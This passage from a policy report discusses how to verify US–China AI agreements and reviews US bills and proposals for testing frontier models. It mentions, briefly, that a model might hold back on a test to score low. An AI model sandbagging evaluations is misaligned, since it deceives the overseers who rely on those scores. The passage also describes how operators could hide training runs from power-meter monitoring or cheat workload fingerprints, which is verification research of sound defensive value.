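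The inspectors reported what they saw, other agencies analysed it, and the president and his advisers judged whether the Soviets were complying. A similar division of labour would suit AI agreements. American testers could tell Washington that a Chinese data centre held more chips than Beijing had declared, then keep working with their Chinese colleagues while politicians judged whether China was complying.

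A president could create an AI inspection agency in the same way, with testers from CAISI, export-control officials who know the chip trade and engineers from the national laboratories. They could rehearse inspections in American data centres before any treaty existed. Staffing the agency would be harder than in 1988. The army could order its missile officers to transfer, but most people who run large AI clusters work for companies that pay far more than the government does.

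Lajoie also began with a finished treaty that listed the sites, set the size of each inspection team and described the missiles. An AI agency created now would have no such treaty, and its inspectors would not yet know what to look for.

### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares follows the rules, and that it has no large undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. There are three main ways to do this:

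| Method | What it proves | What it exposes | Readiness | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting data centres | How many chips are at the declared sites | Where the sites are, how big they are and how their owners built them | Visits could start soon; finding hidden sites depends on intelligence | An inspection agency, with export-control officials tracking chip sales |
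| Checking what a cluster has done | Whether the declared work accounts for the cluster's activity | When and how heavily it runs; possibly code and data | Simulations, early experiments and designs | A joint technical body with engineers from both countries |
| Testing a model without taking its weights | That a particular model got a particular score | The model's abilities, and perhaps the test questions | Parts exist, but no complete system that rivals could trust | CAISSI and a Chinese institute such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

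**Counting chips.** Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording its owner in a register and auditing data centres at random.

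Suppose the register shows 100,000 chips at a site and inspectors find 97,000. The other 3,000 may have broken or be in a secret cluster. Under the assumptions used earlier, 3,000 chips would take about two and a half years to complete a training run just below California's threshold. A gap of this size would therefore need an explanation but would not be cause for alarm. A gap of 30,000 would be far more serious because that many chips could finish the run in three months.

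Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, and inspectors can't count chips at a site they don't know about. Intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden sites, using satellite pictures and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most readily available methods, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster to foreigners would also take an enormous personal risk.

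**Checking what a cluster has done.** During training, thousands of chips repeatedly process data and then combine their results, and the data centre's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable path of a changing signal through noisy data.

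The method was tested on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be only running finished models for users. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it caught 96% or more of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide training, only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training runs, it also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If large runs suffered the same penalty, three months of training would take about six to eleven months.

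The false-alarm rate for a full day's watch was only 0.1%, but inspectors who monitored 100 honest data centres every day would still get about 36 false alarms a year. The two governments would need a private place to discuss them, like the one their predecessors had in Geneva.

A power meter also can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a stricter check based on the electric current that feeds the chips. Inspectors record the pattern of each permitted type of work, and the system flags anything that doesn't match. Hidden work must then closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than just not looking like training. But an operator could cheat by secretly training a model while the inspectors made their recording, and legitimate work of a new type could set off an alarm.

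Network traffic gives more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies everything entering or leaving a data centre and stores a time-stamped hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but recovering the data from the hash is impractical. Inspectors could later pick some of the traffic and ask the operator to show which declared work produced it.

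They wouldn't have to check everything. If a fraction f of the traffic comes from undeclared work, and inspectors choose n pieces at random, their chance of picking at least one undeclared piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the traffic is undeclared, a sample of 60 pieces has about a 95% chance of including at least one undeclared piece. If only 1% is undeclared, the same chance requires about 300 pieces. This assumes that the operator can't invent a convincing explanation for the undeclared pieces, and such explanations are hard to prevent. The device is still only a design, and both governments would have to trust its hardware.

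Chips could also keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it might mean replacing many existing chips. It also depends on trusting the chipmaker. China would be unlikely to accept an American chip's records of what a Chinese company had done without a way to search the chip for back doors.

**Testing a model without taking its weights.** Suppose the US government wants proof that an unreleased Alibaba model can't take over a well-defended network. Alibaba won't hand over the weights, and the American testers don't want Alibaba to see their test. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Alibaba could load its model into one of these clusters and give the Americans a hash of the weights. The Americans would load their test, and only the score would come out. Both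 sides would then watch technicians erase the machines.

This would prove that one set of weights got that score. The Americans would still need evidence that Alibaba later released the same model, and matching hashes would show this only if inspectors could trust the computers that produced them. Inspectors could instead compare the released model's answers with those of the tested one, but the same model can answer slightly differently from run to run. Baker and colleagues list this variation among the problems researchers still have to control.

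Secrecy also can't be complete, because a rival would learn from the score how well the model hacks. A low score might only mean that the model had held back. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proof that a model scored below a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold keeps anyone safe.

None of this technology can yet catch a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the methods based on chips and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. That is probably true for counting chips, but each extra hour in a data centre gives an inspector more chance to learn a competitor's secrets, so governments may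 refuse the access needed to make up for weak technology.

### Whether AI is enough like missiles

The INF Treaty worked partly because inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed. An agreement to eliminate an existing AI model would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors who watched one copy of its weights being destroyed could not rule out another copy on a pocket-sized hard drive.

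Belfield replies that training a new frontier model still takes huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. Writing in 2024, he cited an estimate that a training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. On this view, inspectors should watch the data centres instead of the models, much as nuclear inspectors watch the plants that make bomb fuel. He concedes that the argument would weaken if developers learned to get the same ability with much less computing, or to spread training over many small sites.

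Some of this is already happening, through cheaper training and distillation. The hardware argument therefore supports limits on the largest new training runs, but it offers little support for trying to keep a known dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. An agreement could slow the next frontier model but would do little to stop smaller models from catching up with today's.

Governments can arrange inspections of private property, including the companies that own frontier models. Most American missiles belonged to the armed forces, but Soviet inspectors also spent years at the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private company, Hercules. Hercules depended on defence contracts, however, and had little reason to refuse. AI developers earn most of their money elsewhere and may not want inspectors, since they worry about theft by competitors at home as well as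 spies from abroad. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make them cooperate.

The larger difference may be how much cheating an agreement can tolerate. Podvig and Woolf explain that American and Soviet negotiators designed their treaties to survive a significant violation, with enough warning for the other side to respond. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A single hidden training run could matter much more if it produced a model that gave its owner a large lead in hacking or weapons research. People disagree about how large such a lead could be, and those who think it could be decisive will want more certainty than the INF Treaty offered.

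Inspections under the INF Treaty covered missiles that existed in 1987. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 concerned a new missile and arose long after the inspections had ended, and the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was too vague to settle it. AI models change much faster than missiles, so a commission overseeing an AI agreement would have to revise the rules every few months.

Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think an improvement in American–Soviet relations led to the treaties of 1987 and 1991. If those experts are right, a new inspection agency won't improve relations between Washington and Beijing. But the Standing Consultative Commission began when American–Soviet relations were much worse than in 1987, and the two sides used it for years before either would accept inspectors on its territory. A private commission therefore looks like a more realistic model for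 China and the United States than an inspection agency, at least at first.

### Agreements that can begin without verification

Whether an agreement needs verification depends mostly on how much a government would lose by keeping its promise while the other cheats. If the United States stops its own models from helping terrorists build a bomb, Americans are safer even if China does nothing. The two governments can therefore compare safeguards, share ways of testing models and name emergency contacts without checking on each other, because each loses little if the other contributes less than it promised. They can also start warning each other about incidents without verification, even if some incidents stay hidden.

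Either side can check tests of models with downloadable weights by repeating them, so a joint commission could begin with those tests. It could also agree on what counts as an incident before the first serious dispute, to avoid the kind of trouble caused by the missing definition of a heavy missile. Camp and Bachman suggest that American national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, help run unofficial talks with China. The center could be a good place for engineers to try out verification methods together.

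A promise to test every dangerous model before release needs more checking, since a government that keeps it delays its own companies. A cap on training needs the most checking, because a government that obeys it gives up a possible lead. That government would want chip counts, monitoring of data centres and a search for hidden sites before it agreed.

Work on those methods can start before anyone negotiates a cap. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which people try to defeat the equipment. Either government could run these alone. The US Energy Department, for example, could put power meters on one of its own AI clusters and ask engineers to hide a training run from the meters.

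## Proposals for building stronger institutions quickly

Enlarging an existing office is usually faster than founding a new one. Most American plans therefore start with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has skilled testers but little money and no power over releases. The plans differ mainly in who would test the models and what a developer would have to do after a bad result.

Proposals that need US legislation have little time left, because any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) expected no vote soon. In October the senior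 Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Putting the testing centre into law

The most modest plan is a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the centre under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and three months to appoint a director. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, a more secure arrangement than the informal reporting line of autumn 2026. Within 180 days the centre would also have to publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers, adding a public threshold to the NSA's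 secret one.

Testing would stay voluntary, and the director would have no regulatory power. The bill could also widen the expertise-authority gap, because it forbids any government in the United States, federal or local, to use information that a developer gives the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. If the centre found that a model could take over a bank's network, the developer's lawyers could argue that Commerce may not use that finding to restrict the model. A court might treat the centre's own test results differently from information the developer supplied, but the bill doesn't settle this.

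The bill could also discourage the centre from taking part in the US–China AI dialogue. It lets the centre share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China. It does not forbid contact with Chinese testers, and the president could probably still send the centre's staff to official talks. But without clear authority, a cautious government lawyer would advise them not to go. Congress could solve this by adding one sentence that allows any exchange the president approves in writing.

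The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress has to provide the money separately, and it provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included $100 million a year in a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, FedScoop reported. It also reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that the centre could use more money.

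Few people openly oppose giving the centre a legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's text on the centre to a longstanding bipartisan bill. Another bill, U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act*, begins with a section on the centre. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced it in April, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026).

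### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the testing order, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would make the centre permanent, give it access to classified computers, and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet member. Once the centre had enough skill and staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded.

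OpenAI would be one of the main companies under these rules, and parts of the plan would benefit it. The federal rules would override state laws on the same risks. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had missed a recognised evaluation, which favours companies that already have a testing agreement with the centre. The plan also calls for stricter chip export controls, which would hold back OpenAI's Chinese rivals. Other parts are unfavourable to the company, including annual outside audits, whistleblower protections and the lack of blanket immunity from lawsuits.

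The plan's timing is the part that suits developers best. It sets no date by which the centre must be ready, so a Congress that underfunded the centre would also postpone the duty to submit models. Once that duty took effect, a developer could release any model that the centre had failed to test by a legal deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and the centre could test only two models at once, five developers could each submit a model in the same month and three of those models could go on sale untested. If the United States had promised China that no powerful hacking model would go on sale without a test, a staff shortage could lead it to break that promise three times in a month. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a two-day screening of every model and extending the deadline for those that come near the threshold.

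The plan is better on models that developers have not released, which European and Chinese rules largely do not cover. Outside assessors would periodically examine powerful internal systems and measure progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. A government that waits for a release may learn about such a system months too late.

### Outside assessors and who chooses them

Governments can also get more testers by licensing private ones. A second Obernolte bill before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write rules for developers and for "independent verification organizations". The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Three Republicans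 and three Democrats sponsored it, and in September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act places its duties on companies that are already big, which addresses the common objection that licensing protects big companies because they can absorb the costs. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, taken in over $50 million in three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The licensed verifiers assess only "very large" developers, which have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

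Under these limits, a start-up that had spent $3 billion of investors' money on training but sold nothing would not count as large, however dangerous its model. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the government would need a new law to cover it. Lawmakers in a hurry could lock in this flaw, but they could avoid it by letting the under secretary also lower the computing threshold after public comment.

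The bill's standard for safety is also hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $50 billion to the public, with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, would pass because the expected harm is $10 billion. But if the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected harm ranges from $1 billion to $100 billion, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

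A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict. They would also have to show that they were independent of the industry. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor for the annual audit, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

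*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. The paper argues that this would work better than relying on an independent agency alone, because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened such agencies. One of these rulings, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire members of a commission meant to be independent.

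Having the clearinghouse assign the auditors is a good idea, though Congress has declined to mandate a similar arrangement before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities instead of letting banks choose them, but the final law only ordered a study. The opt-in fee is a weaker idea because a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. Combining the FRONTIER Act's compulsory audits with the federation's method of assigning auditors would prevent developers from avoiding audits or choosing their own auditors.

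The penalties also need to be larger. The June draft set a fine of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, that is 0.02% of revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%. Even so, industry complained about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime." Democrats criticized the draft for overriding state AI laws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Congress could reasonably leave the state laws in force until the federal office has tested its first models.

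Opinion on the revised bill is mixed even among supporters of regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) summarized its view in the title *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's definition of a critical safety incident already includes loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. That could cover an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare statistics, which California's law probably does not cover.

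### A new department or an international agency

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

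A department could put testers, lawyers and export-control officials under one secretary, which in theory would close the gap between expertise and authority. But it would be slow to build, because it would have to hire many of its specialists from scratch. The Department of Homeland Security took in most of its 22 agencies about three months after its founding law was enacted, but those agencies already had staff, budgets and powers. An AI department would need specialists immediately to decide whether a model has a "precursor" trait. The president could also dismiss its secretary at will, so the department would be no safer from political pressure than the Commerce centre. A domestic ban would also not stop Chinese developers.

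Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes national rules and an international agency. At first, developers would notify their government before large training runs. Later, they would submit risk assessments, and they might eventually need regulators' approval for both training and release. A company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of advanced chips. An International AI Agency would then set common standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from the technology.

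Critics of this idea objected that governments disagreed about how dangerous frontier AI was. Belfield replied that testing would supply the evidence. His reply has held up fairly well, since China's latest safety framework and the British institute's reports now describe many of the same dangers. He also pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so an AI agency could start small too.

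Chips are the harder part of Belfield's plan, which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced ones. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it would have to offer to relax those limits as a reward, which is the bargain that opponents of the dialogue fear. That reward would also be worth less to China as it makes better chips of its own. Belfield contrasts his agency, which would monitor companies and data centres, with an earlier proposal for a body that certifies whole countries' regulations. Beijing would probably find the earlier proposal easier to accept, because foreigners would inspect its regulators' work before they asked to see Alibaba's computers. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

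The plans would need these decisions from each government:

| Plan | A US executive order could | Congress would have to | China would have to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Give the centre most of the same duties | Provide lasting legal status, money and special pay | Do nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Raise the director's rank; tell agencies to lend staff and computers | Make tests compulsory; override state laws; provide money | Do nothing, except for any joint incident response |
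| FRONTIER Act | Publish voluntary standards for frameworks and assessors | Impose the duties and create the licences | Do nothing |
| Clearinghouse | Draft standards for auditors and run a voluntary trial | Create lasting oversight and a fee system | Recognise American auditors, if the two sides wanted to share audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Very little | Pass the ban and create the department | Adopt a similar ban, if the aim is to stop the technology everywhere |
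| Belfield's scheme | Begin joint tests and talks on standards | Require approval for training and release | Join the agency and accept its monitoring |

An executive order is much quicker than a law, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI. It also can't provide new funding or create new penalties.

### Ways to hire and test sooner

The inspection agency the Pentagon set up in 1988 started within weeks because it borrowed nearly all its staff. The Commerce centre could borrow cyber specialists from the NSA and weapons scientists from the national laboratories. It could also borrow people from universities and many non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, for up to two years with a possible two-year extension. The Act doesn't cover loans from ordinary companies, where most frontier AI researchers work.

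OpenAI proposes temporary "tours of duty" for people from industry, along with the faster hiring and better pay that the government used for its semiconductor programme. Temporary postings increase the danger of capture, since a tester who expects to return to OpenAI may not want to embarrass it. Refusing to hire people from industry would be worse, as Britain's experience and the loss of Collin Burns suggest. A sensible rule would require recruits to sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from working on their former employer's models for a year.

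Pay is a smaller obstacle if the centre needs only a few top experts. The House bill would let it pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's salary, which is a little under $300,000 but still far less than a leading developer pays. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. Another bill, S. 3952 in the U.S. Senate, would widen the power to hire technical experts and would audit the use of temporary fellows.

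Contractors could start sooner than new employees. They could come from the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use for the NSA's reviews. These include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, the university that developed the ExploitBench hacking test. The federation would model the reviews on the government's existing system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product and officials make the final decision. The same contractors could work for the Commerce centre if the two departments agreed to share them.

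Secure rooms and computers take a long time to build, so the Commerce centre should borrow them from the national laboratories. As owners, the laboratories can decide whose tests come first, but a written agreement could reserve, say, one week in four for the centre.

People who would oppose permanent powers may accept temporary ones. The House bill would expire five years after it became law, and the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly review of the rules on safety frameworks. But an expiry date for the whole office could deter recruits and give developers a chance to end it by lobbying against its renewal. Congress could instead make the office permanent and let its powers over companies expire after two years unless lawmakers renewed them. Two years would cover several generations of models.

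Secrecy is easier to reduce than political control. The House bill lets the director publish evaluations but doesn't require it, and developers must consent before the centre releases their information. A duty to publish each model's score within 60 days, without the test questions, would make it harder for the White House to suppress a result. The president could still replace the director, but people would notice if the reports stopped.

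### An illustrative first year

The sequence below is an illustration, not a published plan. It assumes that the United States expands the Commerce centre and that China names a counterpart, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of the timing follows the House bill, which allows three months to find a director and 180 days to define the models covered.

| Month | National institution | US–China working group |
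|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president orders agencies to lend staff and secure rooms | Bessent and He Lifeng each name a head and a deputy; the two sides exchange a test message |
| 2–3 | A director starts; 15 borrowed specialists arrive; the centre hires its first contractors | The group meets and sorts ten real incidents into those worth reporting and those not |
| 4–6 | About 25 technical staff test their first models; the centre publishes its threshold | Each side runs the same public hacking test on one American and one Chinese open model |
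| 7–9 | Outside experts try to find errors in the centre's tests | The two sides compare scores and write down the test conditions that explain any gap |
| 10–12 | With 40 technical staff, the centre tests two models at once | The group rehearses an escaped-agent incident and reports to both leaders |

Forty technical staff is a realistic target. Britain's institute had more than 30 about eleven months after its first chairman arrived, and the EU's AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety. The working group would have six people on each side: a head, a deputy, two testers, an incident officer and a lawyer. The Cold War's Standing Consultative Commission also had a head and a deputy on each side.

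A first-year budget of $40 million would be twice what the House bill authorises and about half what the British institute receives. The salaries below, apart from the bill's limit for experts, are rough assumptions, and they count everyone for a full year:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specially paid experts | 15 at $400,000, including benefits | $6 million |
| Borrowed specialists | 15 at $250,000 | $3.75 million |
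| Contracted evaluators | 10 at $500,000, including their centres' overheads | $5 million |
| Managers, lawyers and security staff | 10 at $200,000 | $2 million |
| American half of the working group | 6 at $300,000, plus travel | $2 million |
| Computing, secure equipment and new tests | What remains | $21.25 million |

The same staff would have only $1.25 million left for everything else on the bill's $20 million. They could run public benchmarks but would struggle to build anything as difficult as Britain's Zero Energy network. Congress would have to provide most of the extra money and authorise the special pay for the 15 experts, but borrowing staff could start straight away under an executive order.

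The rest of the first year's work needs no new law, so the tests would remain voluntary. If Congress did act, a short temporary law would help most. It could require developers to report models near the threshold and submit them for testing, and it could let Commerce pause a release for a week.

The national work could continue even if Beijing appointed no one to the working group or withdrew from it. The group's mandate would end after 12 months unless both leaders renewed it. The leaders could judge the group by whether a test message reached a duty officer within an hour, and whether the two sides got similar scores when they tested the same model under the same conditions.
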